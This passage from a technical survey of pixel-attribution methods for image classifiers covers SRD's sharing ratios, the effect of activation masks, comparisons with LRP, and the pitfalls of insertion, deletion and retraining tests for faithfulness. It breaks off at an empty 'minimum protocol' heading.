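$$\mu_{i \to c} = \max\Big(\Phi_i^c - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Phi_i^k,\; 0\Big)$$

A position that raises every class equally gets a weight of zero. The class map is the sum of the last layer's iERFs, each multiplied by its weight. The weights don't have to sum to 1.

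One can also compute the same map backwards. Write the sharing ratios of each layer as a matrix $M_l$ and the class weights as a row vector $w$. The map is then $w M_L M_{L-1} \cdots M_1$. Building iERFs from the pixels upwards evaluates this product starting from the right, and passing class relevance down from the last layer evaluates it starting from the left. Both orders give the same result because matrix multiplication is associative. Han and colleagues prove the equivalence by writing both versions as a sum over all paths from a pixel to the last layer, where each path contributes the product of its ratios. The forward version gives an iERF for every PFV in the network, while the backward version gives only the class map but needs just one number per position.

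Han and colleagues state that SRD uses only information the model generates and makes no corrections. They also cite the objection that gradients play no part in the forward computation. Their description of SRD is true of the iERFs, apart from the rule for biases, but not of the class weights, because these use Grad-CAM's gradients and the subtraction and clamping are both corrections.

This matters more for VGG16 than for ResNet50. In ResNet50, only averaging and a linear layer follow the last PFVs, so the gradients are the classifier's weights divided by 49. In VGG16, three fully connected layers follow, so the gradients differ between positions, and Grad-CAM loses these differences by averaging. A VGG16 map therefore combines iERFs from the forward pass with weights that only approximate what the classifier computed.

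### Why SRD uses the values before the ReLU

SRD computes the inner product with the PFV before the ReLU, so a source can get credit for keeping a channel inactive. Suppose two sources contribute (1, −4) and (1, 1). Before the ReLU the total is (2, −3), and the ratios are 14/13 ≈ 1.08 and −1/13 ≈ −0.08. The first source gets the larger ratio because it makes the second channel negative. After the ReLU the PFV is (2, 0), so using it in the inner product would ignore the second channel and give each source 0.5.

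Han and colleagues justify this choice with an experiment they call activation-pattern-only prediction. They ran each ImageNet validation image through a network and recorded which ReLUs were active and which position held the maximum in each max-pooling window. They then ran the network on an input of zeros, using the recorded on/off masks in place of the ReLUs and max-pooling. ResNet50 classified 56.9% of the images correctly this way, compared with 74.4% normally and 0.1% for random guessing. VGG16 reached 57.5%, compared with 69.8% normally. Across the eight networks they tested, accuracy on the zero input ranged from 48.7% to 61.2%.

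ResNet50's accuracy was 52.0% with an input of ones instead of zeros, and about 30% with random noise. In these runs, a value could be negative even where the mask marked the channel as active. When Han and colleagues applied a ReLU after the mask to prevent this, accuracy returned almost to normal, at 73.3% with zeros and 73.7% with noise. They also replaced a single layer's activations with ones and zeros, and accuracy stayed above chance whichever layer they chose.

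These results are less mysterious than they sound, because the masks contain a great deal of information about the image. VGG16's first layer alone has 3.2 million on/off values, while the image has 150,528 numbers. Once the masks are fixed, the whole network is an affine function of its input:

$$f(x) = W_m x + b_m$$

Both $W_m$ and $b_m$ depend on the masks $m$. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) derives this split for ReLU networks in general, with $W_m$ as the gradient. *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (2021) writes it out for three hidden layers with biases $b_1$ and $b_2$ in the first two. The part that doesn't depend on the pixels is

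$$b_m = \hat{w}^{\top}\big(\hat{W}_3 \hat{W}_2 b_1 + \hat{W}_3 b_2\big)$$

where a hat means that the weights from inactive neurons are zero. An input of zeros removes $W_m x$ and leaves $b_m$, so the main experiment measures how well the biases alone can classify, once the image has determined which of them get through. In a ResNet these include the implicit biases of batch normalisation, which *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) counts among the bias terms.

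Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, had already measured this quantity on smaller images. Their results varied widely between datasets:

| Dataset | Whole network | $W_m x$ only | $b_m$ only | Trained without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 71.5% | 62.2% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.8% | 40.3% | 36.5% | 62.8% |
| FMNIST | 94.7% | 76.1% | 24.6% | 94.1% |

The last column limits what the experiment can show. In a network without biases, $b_m$ is zero for every class, so an input of zeros would give chance accuracy even if the masks were just as informative. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) trained AlexNet, VGG16 and a version of ResNet50 on ImageNet without biases, and top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring) fell only marginally. The 56.9% therefore depends partly on how training happened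 to divide the computation between weights and biases.

*Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020) provides better evidence that the masks matter. Lakshminarayanan and Singh used one network to generate the masks, or on/off patterns, and a second, with separately initialised weights, to compute the output through them. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the second network learned to classify about as well as an ordinary one when the masks came from late in the first network's training and stayed fixed. Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that the masks store almost all the information a ReLU network learns.

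These experiments are good evidence for counting inactive channels, but weaker evidence for the way SRD counts them. ReLU maps both −0.1 and −10 to zero, while SRD's inner product depends on the size of the number. A source that pushes a channel far below zero can therefore get a large share for an effect that doesn't reach later layers. An inner product that used only the signs of inactive channels would match the experiment more closely.

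### The difference from relevance propagation

LRP also passes relevance down layer by layer, but for single neurons. Kim and colleagues argue that this is a poor fit for explaining a whole PFV, because that requires combining its channels' scores into one number, and LRP's rules don't specify how.

Kim and colleagues give an example in which one source has relevance scores of (1, −1) for two channels of the target PFV and another has (0.4, 0.4). The second source ranks higher if the scores are simply added (0.8 against 0), but the first ranks higher if their absolute values are added (2 against 0.8) or only the positive parts are (1 against 0.8). They add that this is not a defect of LRP for questions about single neurons.

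The plain sum does have a special claim, since it is the only one of the three that preserves the total relevance, as LRP requires. SRD also combines channels in its own way, as one can see by rewriting the sharing ratio:

$$\mu_{i \to j} = \sum_c \frac{v_{j,c}^2}{\|v_j\|^2} \cdot \frac{\hat{v}_{i \to j,c}}{v_{j,c}}$$

The first factor is a weight for channel $c$, and the second is the share of that channel that basic LRP would give source $i$. In the example with (3, 1), the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The first channel's shares are ⅔, ⅓ and 0, and the second channel's are 0, 2 and −1, so the weighted averages are again 0.6, 0.5 and −0.1.

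This form shows that SRD gives hardly any weight to a channel whose total is close to zero, whereas that channel's LRP shares become huge. SRD becomes unstable only when the whole vector is close to zero, which is less likely with hundreds of channels. The sample images in Han and colleagues' ablation are consistent with this, since tracing single neurons produced very noisy maps. They judged maps computed from vectors after the ReLU to be too sparse.

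One drawback of these weights is that the ratios depend on each channel's scale. Multiplying one channel by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights for it by 10 leaves a ReLU network's output unchanged. Doing this to the second channel of the example changes the partial vectors to (2, 0), (1, 20) and (0, −10), and the ratios from 0.6, 0.5 and −0.1 to about 0.06, 1.86 and −0.92. Basic LRP's shares would stay the same.

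A more serious problem is that the weights don't depend on how later layers use a channel. Suppose the next layer uses only the second channel of (3, 1). The source that contributed (2, 0) then has no effect on later layers, but SRD still assigns it 60% of what passes through this PFV. LRP would assign it zero, because no relevance would reach the first channel. SRD uses the class only in the weights at the last layer, so if a PFV there holds evidence for both a cat and a dog, its iERF is the same for both classes.

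### Results on ImageNet-S50

Han and colleagues compared SRD with 13 other methods on ImageNet-S50, a set of 752 photographs with the outline of each object marked. They used five metrics:

- The pointing game is the share of images in which the highest point of the map lies on the object, with a margin of 15 pixels.
- Attribution localisation is the share of the positive attribution that lies within the object's outline.
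- Sparseness is the Gini index of the map, which is high when a few pixels hold most of the attribution.
- Fidelity sets 200 random pixels to zero and correlates the drop in the logit with the sum of those pixels' attributions.
- Stability is the largest change in the map relative to the change in the image when one adds slight noise, so lower is better.

The table gives results for SRD and seven of the other methods, with VGG16 first and ResNet50 second in each cell. LRP-z⁺ is a variant of LRP that ignores negative contributions.

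| Method | Map size | Pointing game | Localisation | Sparseness | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRD | 7×7 | .945 / .946 | .424 / .544 | .437 / .682 | .179 / .130 | .595 / .600 |
| SRD | 28×28 | .948 / .952 | .566 / .579 | .629 / .628 | .206 / .142 | .406 / .375 |
| SRD | 224×224 | .925 / .953 | .561 / .576 | .788 / .724 | .069 / .082 | .099 / .104 |
| Grad-CAM | 7×7 | .945 / .946 | .431 / .424 | .466 / .411 | .175 / .128 | .583 / .757 |
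| Score-CAM | 7×7 | .937 / .916 | .582 / .381 | .342 / .313 | .167 / .123 | .622 / .827 |
| LayerCAM | 28×28 | .865 / .941 | .435 / .423 | .401 / .349 | .199 / .135 | .423 / .486 |
| FullGrad | 224×224 | .796 / .938 | .362 / .387 | .334 / .262 | .107 / .123 | .203 / .689 |
| LRP-z⁺ | 224×224 | .855 / .543 | .456 / .332 | .535 / .572 | .098 / .012 | .182 / .105 |
| Gradient | 224×224 | .793 / .654 | .394 / .370 | .494 / .488 | .093 / .063 | .181 / .172 |
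| Guided backpropagation | 224×224 | .892 / .871 | .480 / .498 | .711 / .741 | .022 / .022 | .100 / .112 |

Some version of SRD has the best score in four of the five metrics on each network, but the best version depends on the metric. SRD leads on fidelity only at 28×28 and on stability only at full resolution (224×224). Full resolution is the method's main attraction, but at that resolution its fidelity on VGG16 is lower than that of FullGrad, LRP-z⁺ and even the plain gradient. On ResNet50, full-resolution SRD beats LRP-z⁺ and the plain gradient on fidelity, but not FullGrad or any of the coarse methods.

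Several of SRD's leads are very small. On VGG16, its advantage over Grad-CAM in the pointing game is .003, or about two images out of 752. Its fidelity is .206 against LayerCAM's .199, and its stability is .099 against .100 for guided backpropagation. Han and colleagues give no error bars, so these could well be ties. Its localisation lead on ResNet50 is larger, at .579 against .498 for the next best method.

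The size of the map affects fidelity more than the choice of method does. On VGG16, every method with a 7×7 map scores at least .167, and no method at full resolution scores above .107. Even a score of .206 is a weak correlation. Map size probably matters because the test changes only 0.4% of the pixels, scattered over the image. On a smooth map, the sum roughly reflects how many of these pixels fall on the object, but on a fine, sparse map it depends on whether the sample happens to hit a few bright pixels.

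Stability has a similar bias toward sparse maps. The maps are scaled by their maximum, so a map that is nearly zero at most pixels cannot change much in total. SRD and guided backpropagation have the sparsest maps on both networks and the best stability on VGG16.

Han and colleagues published these results at ICLR 2024, a peer-reviewed machine learning conference. The 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues reprints the numbers, so it isn't a second measurement. As of October 2026, searches for the method by name find only work from this group, with no independent replication or critique.

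### Class-centring and other activation functions

Kim and colleagues tested how much the treatment of the class weights contributes to the result by comparing the raw Grad-CAM scores, the scores with the class mean subtracted, and the final version, which also removes negative values. On ResNet50 at full resolution, localisation was .507 with the raw scores, fell to .439 after the subtraction and rose to .576 in the final version. On VGG16 the figures were .490, .404 and .561.

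With the raw scores, SRD's lead over guided backpropagation in localisation nearly disappears (.507 against .498 on ResNet50). Most of the lead therefore comes from a correction at the last layer, which one could also apply to Grad-CAM and other methods. The correction hardly changes fidelity (from .075 to .082 on ResNet50 and from .068 to .069 on VGG16).

Clamping also hides real information. In a picture with a cat and a dog, the signed map for "cat" can show the dog as evidence against that class. The clamped map leaves this evidence out and looks cleaner.

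SRD needs no new rule for other activation functions because it divides each PFV before the activation function applies. Han and colleagues trained ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 with six different functions and measured fidelity for each:

| Activation function | SRD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | .078 | .064 (guided backpropagation) |
| ELU | .214 | .209 (FullGrad) |
| Leaky ReLU | .065 | .031 (Score-CAM) |
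| Swish | .194 | .171 (FullGrad) |
| GELU | .128 | .095 (FullGrad) |
| Tanh | .115 | .107 (FullGrad) |

SRD ranks first in all six cases, though only narrowly with ELU and tanh. The paper reports an LRP-z⁺ result only for ReLU. The consistent ranking suggests that SRD doesn't depend on ReLU, but the correlations are again low. Using the values before the activation is also easier to justify for most of these functions than for ReLU. Leaky ReLU, for instance, shrinks negative values but still passes them on, so their size affects later layers.

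### Altering the map while keeping the prediction

Someone can sometimes change an image imperceptibly so that its attribution map looks completely different while the prediction stays the same. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the map as a check on the model. Han and colleagues tested SRD against such an attack on VGG16, with 100 random pairs of ImageNet images. For each pair, an optimiser looked for a small change $\delta$ to the first image that would make its map resemble the map of the second. It minimised

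$$\lambda_1 \|\phi(x + \delta) - \phi(x_{\text{target}})\|^2 + \lambda_2 \|F(x + \delta) - F(x)\|^2$$

where $\phi$ is the map and $F$ the logits. The first term draws the map towards the target and the second keeps the prediction in place. No colour value could change by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.

Han and colleagues then compared the altered map with the original using a correlation and a structural similarity index. SRD's maps changed least among the six methods tested. The other five were the plain gradient, gradient times input, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and LRP-z⁺. In one example, only SRD's map still showed the goldfish.

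Han and colleagues tested a different map from the one SRD normally produces, setting all class weights to 1 so that Grad-CAM would not influence the result. This isolates the sharing ratios, but the resulting map is the same for every class and shows what the last layer as a whole draws on. An attacker who wanted to mislead a user about the evidence for "goldfish" could also target the class weights, which the test excluded. A map that depends little on the image can also easily achieve high similarity, so resistance to manipulation is weak evidence of faithfulness unless the map also predicts how the network responds to changes in the image.

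## Testing a pixel map by inserting and deleting pixels

A faithful pixel map should predict how the class score changes when parts of the image are removed. The deletion test removes pixels in order of attributed importance and measures how fast the score falls. The insertion test adds them to an empty input in the same order and measures how fast the score rises. Both tests require only the map and a way to run the network, so they can compare methods that work very differently.

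### From pixel flipping to RISE

Bach and colleagues tested LRP by pixel flipping. They worked with images that had only two pixel values, switched the most relevant pixels to the other value and followed the score. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the idea to colour photographs. They divided each image into regions of 9×9 pixels, filled the highest-ranked region with random colours, ran the network again and continued down the ranking. After 100 regions they had changed 15.7% of the image. They summarised the result as the average drop in the score $f$, called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

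$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ of the $L$ replacements, and the angle brackets mean the average over all images. A larger value means a better ranking. For comparison, the team replaced regions in random order. LRP did best on all three datasets. Gradient maps did worse than random order on one of them, a collection of scenes that differed from the network's training images.

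Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave the test its usual form. RISE itself is a method for making maps. It runs the network on thousands of randomly masked copies of the image, then averages the masks, weighting each by the class probability it produced. To test any map, the procedure is as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by their attribution.
2. For deletion, set the next few pixels in the ranking to a constant value. For insertion, start with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restore the next few pixels.
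3. Run the network and record the probability of the class.
4. Repeat until the image is blank (deletion) or complete (insertion).
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels changed and take the area under the curve.

A good map has a small deletion area and a large insertion area. As an example, divide a photograph into four patches and suppose that deleting them in one map's order gives scores of .9, .5, .2, .1 and .05. Each step covers a quarter of the image, and the area beneath it is a quarter of the mean of its two scores:

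$$\tfrac{1}{4}\Big(\tfrac{.9+.5}{2} + \tfrac{.5+.2}{2} + \tfrac{.2+.1}{2} + \tfrac{.1+.05}{2}\Big) \approx .319$$

If a second map's order gives .9, .8, .6, .3 and .05, the area is .544, so the first map is better. Both curves start at .9 and end at .05 because the intact image and the blank one are the same for both maps.

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with three other methods on ImageNet. LIME fits a linear model to the network's responses when groups of pixels are absent, and the sliding-window method covers one square of the image at a time.

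| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | .123 | .677 | .109 | .615 |
| Sliding window | .142 | .662 | .116 | .592 |
| LIME | .122 | .694 | .101 | .617 |
| RISE | .108 | .727 | .098 | .666 |

RISE has the best score in every column, but some of its lead may come from ranking pixels by setting parts of the image to zero, as the deletion test does. Petsiuk and colleagues attribute the better values for ResNet50 to its being the better classifier, but only its insertion areas are better. All four methods have smaller, and so better, deletion areas on VGG16.

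### What each curve measures

Suppose a network recognises a finch from either its head or its wing. Its score is .9 if at least one is visible and .05 otherwise. The photograph has four patches: the head, the wing and two of background. One map ranks the head first and the wing second, and another ranks the head first and the wing last. The table gives each map's areas for this network and for a second network that needs both parts.

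| Network | Rank of the wing | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs either part | Second | .369 | .794 |
| Needs either part | Last | .794 | .794 |
| Needs both parts | Second | .156 | .581 |
| Needs both parts | Last | .156 | .156 |

Insertion measures whether the top-ranked patches are enough for the prediction, and deletion measures whether the network can do without them. If either the head or the wing is enough, inserting the head alone restores the score, so insertion doesn't reveal that the wing is misplaced. If the network needs both, removing the head already destroys the score, so deletion doesn't reveal the error.

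### Choices that can change the ranking of methods

Every reference input has a weakness. Petsiuk and colleagues note that when pixels are inserted onto a plain canvas, the outline of the restored region can become evidence. An oval region might look like a balloon. A blurred canvas avoids such sharp edges, so they use it for insertion. For deletion they prefer a constant value, because a good classifier can often recover a small blurred region from its surroundings. But a constant value doesn't change pixels that already have that value, which is also a problem with the black reference in integrated gradients. Inpainting fills the gap with plausible content, which gives a more natural image but may restore the deleted evidence.

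The number of steps also affects the scores. In the four-patch example, even a perfect map can't get a deletion area below .119, because the first and last scores are fixed. With 20 steps the limit is .024. Removing scattered single pixels also has a different effect from removing whole patches. Petsiuk and colleagues avoid masking pixels independently when they make RISE maps, because slight changes in pixel values can shift the network's score a lot.

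Some studies stop the curve before all the pixels have been inserted or deleted. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) lists cut-offs of 3.6%, 30% and 50% of the pixels. With an early cut-off, the score depends only on the few pixels the map ranks highest.

Measuring the probability instead of the logit can hide a large loss of evidence. If two classes have logits of 10 and 0, the first has a probability of .99995. If deleting a patch halves the first class's logit to 5, its probability is still .993, so the map gets almost no credit for finding that patch. If deleting a patch lowers both logits by the same amount, the probability doesn't change at all.

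One also has to choose whether to track the probability of the predicted class or the true class. Samek and colleagues use the predicted class, which needs no labels and fits the question of why the network gave its answer. On a misclassified image, the true class may start with a probability of only 0.05. The deletion area will then probably be small whatever the map looks like, so averaging over such images makes all methods look more alike.

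The resolution of the map can favour one test over the other. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) tested its own method with grids of different resolutions on 1,000 ImageNet images. Finer grids improved deletion, and coarser grids improved insertion. According to the paper, this is because a spread-out map restores secondary evidence along with the main evidence. The results in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) fit this pattern. On ImageNet, the smooth maps of RISE had a better insertion area than the finer maps of LRP (.50 against .28), but LRP had the better deletion area (.014 against .044). In the same survey, RISE's insertion area was .978 on small images of digits and .61 on CIFAR, so scores from different datasets aren't comparable.

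### Pitfalls in a breast MRI study

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested maps for a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". They removed image patches in four ways: filling them with black, filling them with white, filling them with the lowest intensity in the scan, and attention masking, which leaves the pixels alone but excludes the patch from the transformer's attention step. The black and white fills had values far outside the range of the real scans. The table shows the deletion areas for random order and three of the mapping methods. Gradient Attention Rollout combines the attention matrices of successive layers with gradients, and HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients.

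| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | .355 | .476 | .409 | .512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | .346 | .327 | .342 | .336 |
| Grad-CAM | .347 | .323 | .332 | .336 |
| HiResCAM | .358 | .388 | .383 | .417 |

With black patches, the best map is only .009 better than random order, and the intervals overlap. This is probably because black patches ruin the prediction wherever they are, so their order hardly matters. With attention masking, the same maps beat random order by .176. A study with only black patches and no random control might have reported a ranking that was mostly noise.

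Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how patches are removed. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap places between columns, but their scores differ by at most .010 and the intervals overlap. There is much stronger evidence that the gap to random order changes with the removal method. With attention masking, the two methods tie over the full curve, but Gradient Attention Rollout is slightly ahead over the first 30% of the patches (.110 against .117).

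Another pitfall is comparing class-specific maps with maps that are the same for every class. Attention maps usually don't depend on the class, whereas Grad-CAM starts from one class's score. To compare them fairly, the team averaged the gradient-based maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from .336 to .475, close to the result for random order, while the last layer's plain attention map had .407. Grad-CAM's advantage over attention in this study therefore depended on its use of class information.

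The study's classifier was right on only 57% of the 116 test scans. The paper also gives two different deletion areas, .412 and .445, for another method, GMAR, under apparently identical conditions, so small differences should be treated with caution. Its 95% intervals are probably too wide because the team averaged the interval bounds of the three classes, which ignores that independent errors partly cancel in an average.

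### The problem of unfamiliar images

Sundararajan and colleagues' objection that altered images are unfamiliar to the network can be serious, as the MRI results with black patches show. *Making Sense of Dependence* therefore prefers deletion, which starts with the real image, to insertion, which starts with an artificial one. This helps only for the first few steps, since deletion ends with a blank image.

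One response is to retrain the network. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced Remove And Retrain (ROAR). This method removes the same share of top-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on such images, unfamiliarity can't explain a drop in accuracy.

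ROAR takes a lot of compute because it retrains the model five times for each method and each share of removed pixels. Comparing eight methods at five shares takes 200 training runs. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) therefore ran ROAR only on the small images of CIFAR-10. When integrated gradients or guided backpropagation ranked the pixels, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of them were removed.

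A bigger problem is that ROAR doesn't test the original network. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR measures a series of retrained models, and so mainly indicates whether a method finds the informative features of the dataset. Suppose the original network recognises finches only by the beak, and a faithful map marks the beak. Once the beak is removed, a new network can learn to use the tail instead and remain just as accurate, so ROAR would count the faithful map as a failure. The ROAR paper acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. The new network can also learn to identify the class from the shape of the removed area, for example if that area always follows the outline of a bird.

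Another approach is to fill in the removed pixels better. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) introduced Remove and Debias (ROAD), which replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. This makes the removed area harder to recognise, and ROAD needs no retraining. With this fill, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of .84 when the most important pixels were removed first and .94 when the least important were. Retraining therefore changes the ranking little once the fill is good, but the agreement doesn't show that either ranking is right for the original network.

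Neither reply removes the effect of smoothness. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD. The CIFAR-10 experiment had already suggested such a bias, since smoothing one method's maps raised its result to the level of the best methods. Blurring a map doesn't bring it closer to the network's computation, so at least part of such a gain comes from the test.

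### Why scores from different architectures aren't comparable

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, ran deletion tests on four networks that classify defects on semiconductor wafers. For ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, they used Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of all layers. They used Grad-CAM for the other three. ViT-Tiny had a deletion area of .211, less than half that of either convolutional network (.495 and .525). The 95% intervals didn't overlap, and the order was the same for all three trained copies of each network.

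Further tests ruled out the conclusion that transformers are easier to explain. The table gives deletion areas for one copy of each network. The first three columns are for the wafers and the last is for MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured objects. Swin-Tiny is a transformer that keeps a spatial feature map, as a convolutional network does.

| Network and its usual map | Zero fill | Blurred fill | RISE map, zero fill | Usual map on MVTec AD |
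|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | .221 | .693 | .093 | .770 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | .440 | .700 | .096 | .509 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | .486 | .559 | .091 | .413 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | .544 | .681 | .130 | .671 |

When all four networks used RISE maps, the gap nearly vanished, so most of ViT-Tiny's advantage came from its map rather than the network. With a blurred fill, ViT-Tiny dropped from first to third. Jia and colleagues suggest that its map marks small, scattered patches, and that blurring such a patch leaves enough of the defect for the network to recognise. On MVTec AD, ViT-Tiny came last, although its maps overlapped the marked defects more than any other network's. That part of the study used only one trained copy of each network and 200 images, so it shows that the ranking can change but does not establish a general ranking.

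Map resolution also differs. For these wafer images, Grad-CAM uses a feature map of only 2×2 in Swin-Tiny, whereas ViT-Tiny has 256 patch tokens.

The deletion area also depends on how confident the network is. If a second network's scores in the four-patch example were all two thirds as high, its deletion area would be .213 instead of .319, even though the map ranked the patches equally well. Dividing every score by the first score corrects for this, but not for differences in how networks respond to blank or blurred patches. A fair comparison of maps therefore uses the same network for all of them.

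### Disagreement among criteria

Even with the network, the image and the fill fixed, two reasonable definitions of faithfulness can rank the same maps in opposite order. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for three common criteria. In each, $s$ is the score:

- Sufficiency is $s(x) - s(x^R)$, where $x^R$ keeps only the selected features $R$. Lower is better.
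- Comprehensiveness is $s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$, where $x^{\setminus R}$ lacks the selected features. Higher is better.
- Infidelity is the average of $\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2$ over many changes $I$ to the input, where $\phi$ holds the attributions. Lower is better.

For example, suppose the score for a finch is 1.0 with the whole bird visible, .5 with only the head and .2 with only the wing. Without the head it is .8, and without the wing it is .6. The head is the better explanation by sufficiency, because keeping only the head lowers the score less than keeping only the wing (.5 against .8). The wing is better by comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the score more than removing the head (.4 against .2). Insertion resembles sufficiency and deletion resembles comprehensiveness, each averaged over selections of different sizes.

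Infidelity depends on the values of the attributions, while insertion and deletion depend only on their order. Multiplying every value in a map by ten leaves its deletion score unchanged but can make its infidelity much worse. A good deletion score is therefore no evidence that a pixel with a share of 0.4 contributes twice as much as one with 0.2.

Shanklin and colleagues break each criterion into three choices: which altered inputs to compare, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't determine these choices, which have to be made according to the explanation's purpose. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which lists the main reasons for the decision. The purpose of the notice justifies some of the choices but leaves others open.

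A new method can look like a clear advance or merely equal to existing methods, depending on which criterion a paper reports. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) replaces the black reference image of integrated gradients with a state in which the network gives every class the same probability. In tests on six ImageNet architectures, it improved most clearly on a criterion called Magnitude Aligned Scoring and was only competitive on infidelity and the areas under the insertion and deletion curves.

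### Maps optimised for the test

If a small deletion area and a large insertion area define a good map, one can train a system to produce them. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, do this with a method called Ra-NEM. It trains a second network to produce the map $a$ while the classifier stays unchanged. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(a \mid x) = -\sum_{k \in \mathcal{J}} \delta\big(x,\, \omega(x, \mathrm{top}_k(a))\big)$$

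Here $\mathrm{top}_k(a)$ selects the $k$ highest-ranked pixels, $\omega$ replaces all the others, and $\delta$ measures how close the classifier's output is to its output for the whole image. Each training step uses a few random values of $k$, because computing the whole curve would take too long. Selecting the top $k$ pixels has no useful gradient, so the method uses a smooth approximation. After training, the second network produces a map without a separate optimisation for each image.

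Møller and colleagues prove that the best ranking also gives the best set of pixels of every size if the best set of $k+1$ pixels always contains the best set of $k$. This condition can easily fail. For example, the head may be the most useful single patch even though the wing and tail together are the most useful pair.

They also derive that the insertion area equals one minus the deletion area if both tests use the same fill. In their formula, deletion removes the least important pixels first, so it produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order. RISE removes the most important pixels first, so the two areas can vary separately, as they do in the finch example.

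Møller and colleagues report that Ra-NEM's maps are on average more faithful than those of competing methods and also do well on other criteria. The results on other criteria are more informative, because a method trained to maximise the insertion area should have a large insertion area whether or not its maps match the classifier's computation.

### The same output by a different route

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) shows that a pixel map can be optimised for a high insertion area without reflecting the classifier's computation. Its method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), searches for masks that keep the class score high when 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the image is missing. Each smaller mask lies inside the next larger one, so their average ranks all the pixels. The resulting maps had far higher insertion areas than those of every standard method, but they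 looked like scattered fragments.

To find out how the network reached these scores, the team ran it on the intact image and zeroed channels in the last block of feature maps one at a time. They each time chose the channel whose removal lowered the class probability most, and stopped when the probability fell below half its original value. They then repeated the insertion test with these channels switched off throughout. The ratio $\rho$ is the new insertion area divided by the old one. A low $\rho$ means the restored pixels affect the prediction through the channels that supported the original prediction, and a high $\rho$ means they act mostly through other channels.

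They also ran a version of EQO on an all-black image and counted how often it could make the network predict a requested class. Since this test doesn't start from a photograph, a success can't rest on evidence from one. The table gives the ImageNet results, with VGG16 first and ResNet50 second in each cell.

| Map | Insertion area | Deletion area | $\rho$ | Requested class from a black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
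| Grad-CAM | .453 / .563 | .102 / .139 | .388 / .433 | not tested |
| RISE | .431 / .480 | .103 / .125 | .357 / .382 | not tested |
| EQO | .729 / .849 | .185 / .207 | .793 / .822 | 94.7% / 97.1% |
| EQO with strict ClipGrad | .512 / .590 | .117 / .121 | .360 / .422 | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| EQO with relaxed ClipGrad | .566 / .626 | .081 / .093 | .423 / .458 | 0.1% / 0.1% |

On VGG16, EQO keeps 79% of its insertion area with the channels that mattered most for the original prediction switched off. The remaining area, about .58, is still larger than Grad-CAM's with the network intact. Switching off the same number of random channels hardly changed any method's area, so damage to the network alone doesn't explain the other maps' low ratios.

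Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, restricts the gradients EQO uses to search for a mask. The strict version blocks any gradient that would move an internal activation further from its value on the intact image. The relaxed version only prevents inactive units from becoming active. Both versions lose much of EQO's insertion area but bring $\rho$ back to the range of ordinary methods. The low $\rho$ is useful evidence because the search doesn't optimise $\rho$ directly.

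EQO's deletion areas are the worst in the ImageNet comparison, so ordinary deletion alone would have been a reason for caution. Integrated gradients has the reverse pattern, with the best deletion area on VGG16 (.039) and the worst insertion area (.098). Its maps consist of fine, scattered pixels, and deleting them creates unfamiliar speckle, which may account for part of the drop in the class score.

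The internal checks have weaknesses too. Setting channels to zero can create states that never occur naturally. When Zhang and McMillan removed tokens instead of channels on DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, the ratio no longer singled out EQO, which scored .453 against .467 for a form of LRP adapted to transformers. The black-image test still singled out EQO, with a success rate of 99.5%. On VGG16, one variant of ClipGrad had an unremarkable $\rho$ of .424 but still produced the requested class from a black image 95.2% of the time. The experiments used zero, blurred and single-colour references, and Zhang and McMillan note that a more natural fill such as ROAD's might allow fewer such shortcuts.

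### A minimum protocol

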